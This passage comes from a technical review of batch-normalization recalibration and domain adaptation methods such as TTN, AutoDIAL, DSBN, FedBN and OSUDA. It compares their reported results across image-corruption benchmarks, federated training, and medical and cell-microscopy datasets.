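On CIFAR-10-C, a constant weight of 0.2 did almost as well as TTN, with an average error over the six batch sizes of 13.91%, compared with 13.89% for TTN. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because 0.2 was the best of eleven values tried on the test corruptions. TTN was better on batches of four or more images and worse on batches of one or two. On CIFAR-100-C, TTN's error on single images was 57.7%, compared with 46.8% for the source statistics.

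TTN does badly on very small batches because its weights don't depend on batch size, and Lim and colleagues learned them with 200 images per batch. Training with random batch sizes from 4 to 200 lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C to 13.66%. Multiplying all learned weights by 0.4 reduced the error on single images from 18.0% to 15.2%, but raised the error on batches of 200 from 11.7% to 13.2%.

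TTN's lead is larger on ImageNet-C, but the unadapted network there was unusually weak. Mehrbod and colleagues report an error of 80.6% for a ResNet-50 at the same severity, averaged over 19 corruption types instead of 15. Lim and colleagues also tried only three uniform weights for batches of 64 (0.1, 0.33 and 1). A value between 0.33 and 1 might have done better than all three, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from giving each channel its own weight.

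TTN also helped with natural shifts. For a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and tested with two images per batch, TTN raised mIoU from 43.5% to 47.4% on BDD-100K and from 54.4% to 56.9% on Mapillary. Full replacement lowered both scores. On new Cityscapes images, TTN lowered mIoU by about one point.

Giving the target statistics less weight in the deep layers only partly protected against label shift. When Lim and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C by class and used batches of 200, the error was 18.3% with the source statistics, 35.8% with TTN, and 77.6% with full replacement.

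### Does TTN's gain come from depth?

To find out how finely the weights need to vary, Lim and colleagues replaced the channel weights on CIFAR-10-C with coarser versions:

| Target weights | Error, 200 images per batch | Error, 1 image per batch | Average over six batch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learned for each channel | 11.67% | 17.99% | 13.89% |
| Average of the channel weights in each layer | 12.75% | 18.82% | 14.77% |
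| One learned for each layer | 13.11% | 18.62% | 14.96% |
| Average over the whole network (0.40) | 12.07% | 21.26% | 15.89% |

With 200 images per batch, one weight for the whole network did better than either set of layer weights. TTN's advantage in large batches therefore comes from differences between channels within a layer, not from the decline with depth. Weights that varied by layer were more useful in small batches.

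The sensitivity score matters less than the training that follows it. Using the starting weights without training gave an average error of 15.61%. Training from random weights, without the term that pulls them toward w₀, gave 14.49%, and the full method gave 13.89%. The choice of training augmentations had little effect. For batches of 200, the error was 11.78% with color changes alone and 11.67% with the full set.

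Fixed weights don't change with the size of the shift in deployment, a problem Lim and colleagues leave to future work. In *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose a correction for each layer that requires neither training nor tuning. AutoDIAL instead learns its mixing weights together with the network.

### Selecting channels that are insensitive to class

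TTN's score measures sensitivity to a change of domain, which corresponds to Δ. Vianna and colleagues' method, Hybrid-TTN, scores sensitivity to class, which corresponds to δ. Before deployment, it runs labeled source images through the network one class at a time. For each class c and each channel, it computes:

score = (μ_c − μ_s)² + (σ_c − σ_s)²

The method then adds up each channel's scores, weighted by how common each class is expected to be in the target batch. Within each layer, the channels with the highest totals keep their source statistics, and the rest take target statistics. The share that keeps source statistics rises linearly from 0% in the first BN layer to 100% in the last. Halfway through the network, a layer with 64 channels would keep source statistics for its 32 most class-sensitive channels.

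The first pass assumes that all classes are equally common. The second pass estimates the actual class frequencies from the first pass's predictions and uses this estimate to choose the channels again.

The score doesn't divide by the channel's own variance. If one channel has activations ten times as large as another's but separates the classes equally well, its score is 100 times as high. Schneider and colleagues' normalized distance would avoid this problem.

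Vianna and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 batches that each contained a single class:

| Channels that take target statistics | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| All | 19.9% | 17.0% |
| Hybrid-TTN, first pass only | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Hybrid-TTN, both passes | 87.0% | 63.0% |
| Hybrid-TTN, true class frequencies | 87.2% | 67.3% |

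When they kept the depth rule but ranked the channels at random, accuracy on clean images was 73.1%, so depth alone recovered 53 of the 67 points that the full method gained over complete recalibration. In TTN's results on large, mixed batches, by contrast, the pattern by layer didn't help. Depth seems to matter most when the class mix has changed.

Hybrid-TTN limits the harm, but it still lost 8 points on clean images. Its second pass also makes prediction slower, at 0.89 seconds compared with 0.39 seconds for ordinary prediction-time BN.

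### Does a rule carry over between architectures?

Among residual convolutional networks, the general approach of recalibrating only the earlier layers carries over better than any exact cutoff. Burns and Steinhardt recalibrated the first 21 of 37 layers (57%), while Vianna and colleagues found that recalibrating roughly the first 27% to 50% worked well. Neither result establishes a best cutoff, and Burns and Steinhardt tried only a few.

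Hybrid-TTN needs no cutoff because it uses the same straight line for every network. Vianna and colleagues applied it unchanged to a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and ranked six methods across many combinations of corruption and class mix. Hybrid-TTN had a median rank of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on ImageNet, ahead of the unadapted network (2.0 and 2.8) and ordinary prediction-time BN (4.5 and 4.4). These rankings depend on how many test batches had unusual class mixes, but they show that the rule can work on more than one network. TTN has a separate weight for each channel, so a new network needs its own scoring and training.

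The opposite choice can work better for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On ImageNet, Mehrbod and colleagues got better results by applying their quantile recalibration only in the top half of the network. They suspect that the correction misses the residual stream, the running sum that passes around each block, so uncorrected signals still reach later blocks. The shortcut in Nado and colleagues' ResNet-20 might cause a similar problem. The transformer result doesn't contradict the evidence that deep layers are sensitive to class, because it concerns a different correction and batches without deliberate label shift.

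For a new network, a user can look for a cutoff with labeled source data. The user corrupts some source images, forms some batches with all classes and others with only a few, and recalibrates progressively more layers, starting from the input. A suitable cutoff raises accuracy on the batches with all classes without lowering it much on the batches with few. The corruptions need to resemble those expected in use, as they do when choosing N this way, and the class mixes also need to match.

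## What changes when each domain has its own normalization during training?

Recalibration happens after training, so the convolution weights, γ and β are not adapted to the target images. If unlabeled target images are available during training, a network can train on them alongside the labeled source images, normalize each domain separately, and learn weights that suit both. This usually raises accuracy more than recalibration does, but much of the extra gain seems to come from additional loss terms on the target images. Most of these methods also require retraining for each new target.

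### AutoDIAL: learning how far to separate the domains

Carlucci, Porzi and colleagues (2017), in *AutoDIAL*, replace BN layers with layers that treat source and target images differently. Each training batch contains images from both domains. For target images, the layer mixes the two sets of statistics with a target weight w between 0.5 and 1. For source images, it swaps the weights:

mean for target images = w · μ_t + (1 − w) · μ_s

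mean for source images = w · μ_s + (1 − w) · μ_t

The variance is that of the mixed data, as in TTN. Each layer has one w, which gradient descent trains along with the other weights.

At w = 0.5, the two formulas are identical. The layer then applies the same transformation to both domains and leaves the difference between them in place. At w = 1, each domain gets only its own statistics, as in AdaBN. In the one-channel example, where a source activation x becomes 0.5x + 2 in the target, the outputs are:

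| w | Output for a source image | Output for a target image | Distance between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78x − 0.78 | 0.39x + 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.80x − 0.40 | 0.46x + 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 1 | x | x | 0 |

The target images have no labels, so AutoDIAL trains on them with an entropy loss:

total loss = classification loss on source images + λ · average of (−Σ p_k log p_k) over target images

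Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The entropy is 0 when the prediction is completely certain and 3.43 when all 31 classes are equally likely. Lowering it favors networks that separate the target images into distinct classes. Tent later also lowered entropy, but on test batches. After training, AutoDIAL stores the mixed statistics, so it can classify images one at a time.

Carlucci and colleagues found that the learned values of w were nearer to 1 in lower layers than in layers close to the classifier. This pattern appeared in both of their networks, AlexNet and Inception-BN, but was clearer in AlexNet. The finding doesn't cover the earliest layers, because the researchers used w only in the last three, fully connected layers of AlexNet and fixed it at 0.5 in the first three blocks of Inception-BN.

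Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Normalization*, report the opposite pattern. They put AutoDIAL's layers into a ResNet-50 and found that w approached 1 in the deeper layers. They consider this consistent with AutoDIAL's plot for Inception-BN, but Carlucci and colleagues describe that plot as showing the opposite. In the ResNet-50, w was above 0.9 in every layer, so the domains were kept almost fully separate throughout. These experiments therefore don't establish how the best degree of separation changes with depth.

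### How much of AutoDIAL's gain comes from mixing?

On Office-31, AutoDIAL reached an average accuracy of 82.2% with Inception-BN, compared with 76.7% for AdaBN. It also raised accuracy in transfers where AdaBN had slightly lowered it, such as from 57.9% to 64.2% in the transfer from webcam images to Amazon's product pictures.

AutoDIAL differs from AdaBN in its learned mixing, its entropy loss and its use of target images during training. To separate these effects, Carlucci and colleagues compared four versions of AlexNet on Office-31. One trained only on source images, and another added the entropy loss. The other two had the entropy loss and the new layers, with w fixed at 1 in one and learned in the other.

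The entropy loss alone had mixed effects. It sharply reduced accuracy on Amazon pictures for networks trained on webcam or SLR images, where labeled images were scarce and the shift was large. A plausible reason is that a network that misclassifies many target images can lower its entropy by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Adding the new layers always raised accuracy substantially, but every version with these layers also used the entropy loss, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the layers by themselves. Learning w worked better than fixing it at 1 in all but one transfer.

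Wang and colleagues' results help here because they changed the normalization and kept the losses the same. They trained a ResNet-50 on Office-31 with DANN and CDAN, two methods that train a network's features to fool a classifier that tries to tell the domains apart:

| Normalization | Accuracy with DANN | Accuracy with CDAN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN, both domains in one batch | 82.2% | 87.7% |
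| AdaBN | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| AutoDIAL's layers | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Separate statistics | | 88.5% |
| TransNorm | 86.0% | 89.3% |

AutoDIAL's layers beat AdaBN by only 0.8 and 1.1 points in this test, while the full AutoDIAL method beat it by 5.5. So most of AutoDIAL's lead probably comes from combining the entropy loss with alignment. But the comparison may understate the value of the layers, because DANN and CDAN already align the domains in another way. With CDAN, fully separate statistics did slightly better than a learned mixture. This contradicts the AlexNet result, so the case for mixing the statistics rather than keeping them separate is weak.

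TransNorm, Wang and colleagues' own method, normalizes each domain with its own statistics but shares γ and β. It then gives more weight to channels that behave similarly in both domains. For each of the C channels in a layer, it computes a distance d and a weight a:

d = |μ_s/σ_s − μ_t/σ_t|

a = C · (1 + d)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + d_k)⁻¹

The sum runs over all channels in the layer, and the layer multiplies each channel's output by 1 + a. If a layer has two channels with distances of 0 and 1, it multiplies the first by 2.33 and the second by 1.67. The method adds no learned parameters. With CDAN, separate statistics and channel weights each contributed half of TransNorm's 1.6-point gain over ordinary BN.

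### DSBN: a full branch for each domain

Chang and colleagues' domain-specific batch normalization (DSBN) gives each domain its own mean, variance, γ and β. The domains share all other weights. In a ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million parameters, each additional domain adds 53,120 learned parameters, two for each BN channel.

Separate values of γ and β for each domain could correct errors that standardization introduces. For example, if one class is more common in the target than in the source, subtracting the target mean shifts the features of every class, and a separate β could shift them back. But the network can learn this correction only from a loss on the target images. DSBN gets this loss from pseudo-labels, which are a network's predictions treated as true labels.

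Training has two stages. Stage one takes an existing adaptation method and replaces its BN layers with DSBN. Chang and colleagues used two such methods. MSTN fools a domain classifier and also pulls together the centers of each class in the two domains, while CPUA aligns the predicted class probabilities. Stage two trains a network on true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target. The pseudo-label of an image is the class with the highest value of:

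(1 − λ) · score from the stage-one network + λ · score from the network in training

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. λ is 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. The network therefore learns almost entirely from its own predictions during the second half of stage two.

The main test was VisDA-C, which has 152,409 synthetic images as the source and 55,400 real photographs as the target, in 12 classes. A ResNet-101 trained only on the synthetic images classified 52.4% of the photographs correctly. The table shows what happened with each combination of normalization layers:

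| Stage one | Stage two | Accuracy with MSTN | Accuracy with CPUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | none | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| BN | BN | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| BN | DSBN | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| DSBN | none | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| DSBN | BN | 71.1% | 69.4% |
| DSBN | DSBN | 80.2% | 76.2% |

Stage two always lowered accuracy with ordinary BN and always raised it by 4 to 8 points with DSBN. Pseudo-labels therefore helped only when the domains had separate branches. Repeating stage two three more times, with better initial pseudo-labels each time, raised MSTN's accuracy from 80.2% to 82.7%. The gains were much smaller on Office-31, where the full method raised MSTN's accuracy from 86.5% to 88.3%.

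Chang and colleagues passed source and target images through the network in separate batches, which complicates the comparison between DSBN and ordinary BN. Even ordinary BN normalized each domain with its own statistics during training. It differed from DSBN in sharing γ and β between domains, and in keeping one running average over both domains for use at test time. In the one-channel example, the training batches had means of 0 and 2, but the running mean would settle near 1, so the ordinary network would make predictions using statistics it had never trained on.

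Part of DSBN's lead may therefore come from avoiding this mismatch. Applying AdaBN to the ordinary network after training would be a simple control, since it would correct the network's stored statistics but leave γ and β shared. The ablation doesn't include this control, so it can't show how much the separate γ and β contribute.

### Several source domains

DSBN extends to several labeled sources by adding a branch for each. Chang and colleagues compared merging all the sources into one dataset with keeping them separate. In the separate case, the training loss is an average over the sources, and a DSBN network also has a branch for each source. The table gives results for the two hardest targets, Amazon pictures from Office-31 and ordinary photographs from Office-Home:

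| Source data | Amazon, BN | Amazon, DSBN | Photographs, BN | Photographs, DSBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 72.7% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% |
| All sources, merged | 71.3% | 73.2% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| All sources, separate | 69.9% | 75.6% | 81.4% | 83.0% |

On Amazon pictures, separating the sources lowered accuracy with ordinary BN and raised it by 2.4 points with DSBN. On Office-Home's photographs, it changed accuracy by less than a point with either kind of layer, and most of the improvement came from having more source data. The other two Office-31 targets were too easy to be informative, since accuracy was above 99% whenever the network had two sources.

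### Training a network to expect recalibration

Training can also prepare a network for recalibration without using any images from the eventual target. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) uses training data that come in many known groups, such as the handwriting of different people. Its ARM-BN method changes ordinary training by drawing each batch from a single group, and changes prediction by computing the normalization statistics from the current batch, as in training.

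Ordinary training batches mix all the groups, so the weights never adjust to the statistics of a single group. ARM-BN draws each training batch from one group, so the training loss measures how accurate the network is after normalizing with that group's statistics, as it will have to do in use.

The table compares ARM-BN with an ordinary network, before and after recalibration. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the test groups, then the accuracy on the worst group.

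| Dataset | Ordinary network | Recalibrated | ARM-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 80.1% / 62.9% | 81.1% / 66.9% | 85.7% / 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 69.8% / 49.6% | 79.4% / 62.5% | 80.9% / 71.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 41.4% / 19.3% | 42.8% / 23.9% | 44.9% / 27.7% |
| Rotated digits | 93.6% / 74.3% | 93.9% / 75.1% | 95.3% / 82.8% |

For the two corruption benchmarks, all the networks were trained on 56 combinations of corruption type and severity, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier results for networks trained on clean images. The 22 test combinations mostly involved corruption types not used in training. ARM-BN helped the worst groups most, improving on plain recalibration by 3.8 to 8.6 points.

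The benefit of this kind of training is clearest on handwriting, where recalibrating the ordinary network gained 1 point and ARM-BN gained 5.6. Zhang and colleagues show a character that could be a "2" or an "a", depending on who wrote it. A network trained with one of their methods correctly labeled it "a" when given 50 characters by the same writer, but "2" when given only two. The correct label for the same shape differs between writers, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. Other characters in the batch supply information that the single image lacks.

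This ability could backfire if each training group contained only one class. Zhang and colleagues point out that an adaptive network could then learn to solve the task by giving every image in a batch the same label. Such a network would presumably do badly on batches with several classes, so the training groups should have realistic class mixes.

Like prediction-time BN, ARM-BN needs test images from one group, but they don't have to arrive together. In a test on Tiny ImageNet-C, the network updated its statistics after every image and came close to its usual accuracy within 25 images, even though it had trained on batches of 50.

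### Keeping normalization local in federated training

In federated training, several organizations or devices, called clients, train a shared network without pooling their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data, and a server then averages the copies and sends the result back. The standard version, FedAvg, averages the BN layers along with everything else. If a channel has a mean of 0 at one client and 2 at another, both receive a mean of 1, which is wrong for both.

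Two methods keep some or all of each BN layer at the client. Andreux, Ogier du Terrail and colleagues (2020) introduced SiloBN in *Siloed Federated Learning for Multi-Centric Histopathology Datasets*, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced FedBN in *FedBN*.

| Method | Means and variances | γ and β | Other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | averaged | averaged | averaged |
| SiloBN | local | averaged | averaged |
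| FedBN | local | local | averaged |

On tissue images from five hospitals, SiloBN had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for FedAvg on the same network. But FedAvg reached 0.89 when Andreux and colleagues removed the BN layers, so in this test local statistics mainly fixed a problem that BN had caused. They note that their network was shallow and worked better without BN, which isn't typical of larger networks.

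FedBN's clearest gains came when the clients' images looked very different from one another. In a test with five collections of digits, it raised accuracy on photographed house numbers from 62.9% to 71.0%, but improved accuracy on the other four by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. In another test, four clients each had 62 training images of office objects. Their average accuracy was 65.1% when they trained alone, 62.7% with FedAvg, and 70.5% with FedBN.

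Collaboration didn't help every client. In a third test, a client with only quick line drawings reached 73.1% accuracy by training alone but 71.3% with FedBN. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not compare FedBN with SiloBN in these tests, so it is unclear whether keeping γ and β local helps more than keeping only the statistics local. Both teams expect local BN to make attacks on the clients' private data harder, but neither measured this.

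### Wrong pseudo-labels and unfamiliar classes

Training on pseudo-labels can reinforce a network's mistakes. When Chang and colleagues combined DSBN with CPUA, stage two raised average accuracy on VisDA-C from 71.9% to 76.2%, but accuracy on knives fell from 37.9% to 20.6%. With MSTN, the same procedure raised accuracy on knives from 42.8% to 75.1%. A user without target labels could not measure these changes, and a higher average can hide a large drop in one class.

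The problem is worse if the target contains classes that the source lacks. Every pseudo-label for an image from such a class is wrong, and AutoDIAL's entropy loss pushes the network to assign the image confidently to some known class. *Universal Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2020) changes the entropy loss to allow for unknown classes. Its method, DANCE, sets an entropy threshold of log(K)/2, where K is the number of known classes. It lowers the entropy of predictions well below the threshold and raises the entropy of those well above it, so that the network can reject the high-entropy ones as unknown. It ignores predictions near the threshold.

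DANCE keeps separate BN statistics for source and target as a weak form of alignment, because strong alignment can do harm when the classes differ. On a version of VisDA whose target lacked some of the source classes, DANN lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 38.7%, while DANCE raised it to 73.7%. DANCE also trains the network to cluster similar target images, so this result doesn't show how much separate normalization contributed. The earlier evidence on class frequencies suggests that even weak alignment through BN carries some risk when the classes differ.

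### New domains and missing domain labels

A network with several normalization branches needs a domain label for each image to choose the right branch. Choosing is easy when each client or camera has its own branch, but not when images arrive in an unlabeled mixture. Images from a new domain have no matching branch.

In both SiloBN and FedBN, a new client recalibrates by computing its own means and variances. It uses the shared γ and β in SiloBN, or the average of the existing clients' values in FedBN. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested FedBN this way on two altered versions of the MNIST digits. Its accuracy was 92.45% and 94.61%, compared with 91.28% and 93.55% for FedAvg. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps each client's weights close to the shared ones, came within 0.3 points of FedBN on both. Separate normalization during training therefore gave a new domain only a small advantage,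 and recalibration still carries its usual risks, such as an unusual class mix in the new client's data.

If the training data have no domain labels, an algorithm can try to infer them. Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 method that discovers hidden source domains and uses them for alignment. Zhang and colleagues trained a generative model to sort rotated digits into 12 groups without rotation labels, and it learned to encode rotation. They then trained ARM-CML, a relative of ARM-BN that summarizes each batch with a small extra network. Accuracy on the worst rotation was 74.3% for an ordinary network, 81.7% for ARM-CML with the inferred groups and 88.7% with the true groups. The inferred groups thus gave about half the benefit of the true ones, on a simple dataset where rotation was the main difference between groups.

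Recent work on tissue images also tries to reduce dependence on known domains. *FedHisto-PAST* (2026), a paper on classifying lung tissue across sites, cites FedBN and SiloBN as the methods that keep normalization local. It also describes FedStain, which models stain statistics so that a network can generalize to new domains. It contrasts such methods with training a network to make consistent predictions on matched views of the same tissue. Training for consistency doesn't in itself require a separate branch for each hospital, but it can prepare the network only for stain differences that resemble those between the training views.

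## Does it remove differences between scanners, hospitals and recording sessions?

Recalibration can recover much of the accuracy that a network loses on data from a new device, but it can also make a working network useless. In one study of tissue slides from new hospitals, it recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. In another test on tissue from the same hospitals, it lowered a good classifier's accuracy to chance level because the batches didn't contain a representative mix of tumor and healthy tissue.

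### New equipment and new patients

A scanner or a staining procedure alters all of its images in a similar way, much as the satellite sensor did, so recalibration has a good chance of undoing the change. Hospitals also have plenty of unlabeled images. Recalibration uses the trained network but not its training data, so the hospital that supplied the data doesn't have to share it. *Adapting Off-the-Shelf Source Segmenter for Target Medical Image Segmentation* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2021) gives privacy and data storage as reasons for adapting a network without its source data.

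A new hospital usually has different patients as well as different equipment. Liu, Xing and colleagues point out that the incidence of a disease can vary between countries, and the size of tumors between populations. These differences also affect the batch-normalization statistics, and removing their effect by recomputing the statistics can shift the decision boundary in the wrong direction, as in Burns and Steinhardt's example of label shift.

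The effects of a hospital's equipment and its patients on batch-normalization statistics can be impossible to separate. *MS-Net* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2020) combined magnetic resonance (MR) scans of the prostate from three hospitals with different scanning equipment. At one hospital, 17 of the 19 scans came from patients with prostate cancer. That hospital's statistics therefore reflect both its scanner and its patients' disease, and unlabeled scans can't show how much each contributes.

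The number of images can also be misleading, because slices from the same patient resemble one another. If n slices come from patients with m slices each, and ρ is the correlation between two slices from the same patient, the mean is only as precise as one from this many independent slices:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 10 patients contribute 100 slices each and slices from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 slices are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Doubling the slices per patient would leave that number at about 20, while doubling the number of patients would raise it to about 40.

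Many segmentation networks use instance normalization instead of BN. Instance normalization computes a separate mean and variance for each image, both in training and in use, so these networks store no source statistics to recalibrate.

### Tissue slides from five hospitals

The clearest evidence on recalibration alone comes from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The slides differ in color because each laboratory stains tissue slightly differently. A network classifies small patches of a slide by whether they contain tumor.

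*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on one hospital and tested it on the other four. The table gives the average accuracy at the four new hospitals, by the number of unlabeled patches per class available for adaptation:

| Method | 5 per class | 50 per class | All (over 15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
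| AdaBN | 82.6% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| Training on pseudo-labels | 82.5% | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| Bottom-up feature restoration | 84.5% | 87.0% | 89.7% |

Accuracy at the source hospital was 99.3%, so AdaBN recovered 65% of the lost accuracy (28.2 of 43.5 points). On ImageNet-C, recalibration recovers less than a third of the loss. Feature restoration, the paper's own method, stores a histogram of each feature on the source data, then trains the network, starting with the early layers, until the histograms on the target data match the stored ones.

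With all the patches, the larger methods gained another 6 or 7 points, but the comparison favors them slightly because the paper used labeled target images to choose settings, as it says most work in this field does, and AdaBN has no settings to choose. The result with five patches per class is also too optimistic for a clinic. Ten patches were enough because half contained tumor and half did not, and a clinic can't arrange that balance without labels.

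Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal (2022), in *FUSION*, tested what happens without a suitable mix. They trained an EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on one Camelyon17 hospital and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. They also trained a second version on images with random color changes. The averages over the four other hospitals were:

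| Statistics | Ordinary training | Training with color changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 53.4% | 84.0% |
| Current batch, unrepresentative class mix | 52.9% | 53.1% |
| Current batch, representative class mix | 85.8% | 91.0% |
| Whole target set | 85.9% | 91.5% |

Batches without a representative class mix removed all the benefit of recalibration. For the network trained with color changes, they also lowered balanced accuracy from 84.0% to 53.1%. Shuffling a large collection of patches gives representative batches without labels. A hospital that processes one slide at a time can't do this, and a healthy patient's slide would give batches of only healthy patches.

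Changing colors during training, which teaches the network to tolerate different stains, raised the average almost as much as recalibration did. Using both raised it to 91.5%, 7.5 points higher than color changes alone. A study that recalibrates only a network trained without color changes may therefore overstate what a hospital would gain.

FUSION itself combines the source with the target in an unusual way. Most methods mix the statistics, but FUSION normalizes each activation twice and mixes the results:

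output = γ · [w · (x − μ_t)/σ_t + (1 − w) · (x − μ_s)/σ_s] + β

In the one-channel example, with w = 0.5, this turns the corrupted activation 0.5x + 2 into 0.75x + 1. The offset is then 1.33 times the spread, while mixing the statistics would leave it at twice the spread. FUSION raised balanced accuracy by less than 2 points on average compared with using statistics from the whole target set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues picked w from four values between 0.6 and 0.9 by grid search, which requires labeled images to score each value.

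Their results were less favorable when the network had to outline regions in larger images. They trained this network on a different hospital, and the table gives its Dice scores:

| Target hospital | Source statistics | Whole target set | FUSION |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 62.8 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| C2 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| C3 | 58.2 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| C4 | 50.5 | 41.0 | 48.1 |

Recalibration helped at three hospitals and lowered the score by almost 10 points at the fourth, C4. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that segmentation batches automatically represent the classes, because a single image contains pixels of several classes. But the class proportions can differ between hospitals, so class mix may still have caused the loss at C4. The smaller gains are uncertain because scores varied widely between runs or images, with standard deviations of 8 to 14 points for the source statistics.

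### OSUDA: from source to target statistics

OSUDA, the method of Liu, Xing and colleagues, adapts a trained segmentation network in three ways. It replaces the source statistics over a series of training steps, discourages changes in γ and β, and trains the network to make confident predictions on the target images. At step t, the mean is:

mean = (1 − η_t) · batch mean + η_t · source mean, where η_t = η₀ · e^(−t)

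The variance follows the same rule. The target weight is therefore w = 1 − η₀e^(−t). If η₀ is 1, w is 0 at the start, 0.63 after one step, 0.95 after three and 0.99 after five. Adaptation runs for 100 passes over the target data. If t counts single steps, as the paper defines it, the source statistics lose almost all their weight within the first few steps, and each batch is then normalized with its own statistics.

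Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) added training on pseudo-labels to the method in *Memory Consistent Unsupervised Off-the-Shelf Model Adaptation for Source-Relaxed Medical Image Segmentation*. They tested three transfers: from high-grade to low-grade brain tumors, from outlining brain tumors in T2-weighted MR scans to outlining them in three other types of MR scan, and from MR to computed tomography (CT) scans of the heart.

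One version of OSUDA leaves out the loss that rewards confident predictions. The only remaining loss penalizes changes in γ and β, and it is already zero at the start, so it gives the network no reason to change any weight. This version should therefore be close to recalibration alone, although the two papers don't describe it that way. Average Dice scores were:

| Transfer | Source statistics | OSUDA without confidence loss | OSUDA | With pseudo-labels | Best method with source data |
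|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade to low-grade tumors | 58.4 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.9 | 64.0 |
| T2-weighted to other MR scans | 22.6 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 66.3 |
| Heart MR to CT | 17.2 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 76.0 |

In the two transfers that changed how the images were made, adapting the statistics accounts for nearly all of OSUDA's gain. It closed 78% of the gap between the unadapted network and the best method that also used source data. The transfer between tumor grades changed the patients' disease but not the types of scan, and adapting the statistics closed only 42% of a much smaller gap. This is consistent with recalibration correcting for differences in equipment better than for differences between patients.

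The size of the gain on the heart scans is less certain, because the unadapted score of 17.2 comes from an earlier paper by other researchers. The tests also don't show how well OSUDA would work at a new hospital with the same type of scanner, where the images would differ less.

Scores varied with batch size up to about 10 slices and were nearly stable beyond that. Liu, Xing and colleagues used 12. They consider the method hard to apply to networks that process a whole scan in three dimensions, because there are too few scans for reliable statistics. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) found the same problem with a three-dimensional network that segments breast tumors on MR scans. Methods that took their statistics from a single test scan did worse than the unadapted network, and the paper concludes that one scan can't represent the target distribution.

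### MR scanners with their own normalization layers

Much of the work on MR scanners gives each scanner or hospital its own BN branch during training, so its results don't measure the effect of recalibration alone. In *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols* (2018), Karani, Chaitanya and colleagues trained a network with three such branches, each on 30 scans from a different scanner or protocol. For a new scanner, they copied the branch that worked best and trained the copy on a few labeled scans, keeping the convolution weights fixed.

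| New domain | Closest existing branch | Branch trained with 4 labeled scans | Separate network trained on 20 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted scans from Caltech | 46.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| T2-weighted scans from the IXI collection | 28.8 | 71.5 | 81.0 |

These Dice scores show that changing only the BN layers can adapt a network to a new scanner. Training all the weights on the same four scans did slightly better on the first new domain (85.2) and clearly better on the second (78.5), but the network lost accuracy on the old scanners. After it was adapted to the second domain, its score on one old scanner fell from 85.3 to 7.5. With separate branches, the old scores can't change because the old branches aren't modified.

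The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is possible without labels, because Karani and colleagues didn't test new means and variances with the old γ and β. They also took the true segmentations from FreeSurfer, a standard brain-analysis program, instead of from outlines by human experts.

In the prostate study, networks trained on one hospital's data had Dice scores of about 90.5 at that hospital but only 50 to 76 at the others. A single network trained on data from all three hospitals scored 90.3 with ordinary BN and 90.9 with a separate branch for each hospital. The full MS-Net method reached 91.7 by adding a temporary decoder for each hospital and training the main network to match the decoders' outputs.

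The separate branches gained only 0.7 points. A much simpler step, scaling each scan to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before it entered the network, had already removed most of the differences and raised the score from 87.1 to 90.3. The test set was also small, about a fifth of 79 scans. The study didn't test new hospitals, so it shows that separate normalization can help hospitals pool their data, but not that it helps a hospital whose scans weren't used in training.

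### Experimental batches in cell microscopy

In cell microscopy, images from different experimental batches (groups of experiments run at the same time) look different even when the biologists follow the same procedure. *RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset designed to study this problem. It contains 125,510 images of human cells from 51 experimental batches, run at least a week apart. Each batch repeats the same 1,108 treatments, which switch off different genes, and the network has to identify the treatment from the image.

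| Method | Accuracy, new batches | Accuracy, batches seen in training | How often a classifier identifies the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BN | 75.1% | 91.1% | 59.2% |
| AdaBN | 87.1% | 91.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | 71.2% | 89.1% | 1.8% |
| Both | 86.2% | 90.2% | 2.3% |

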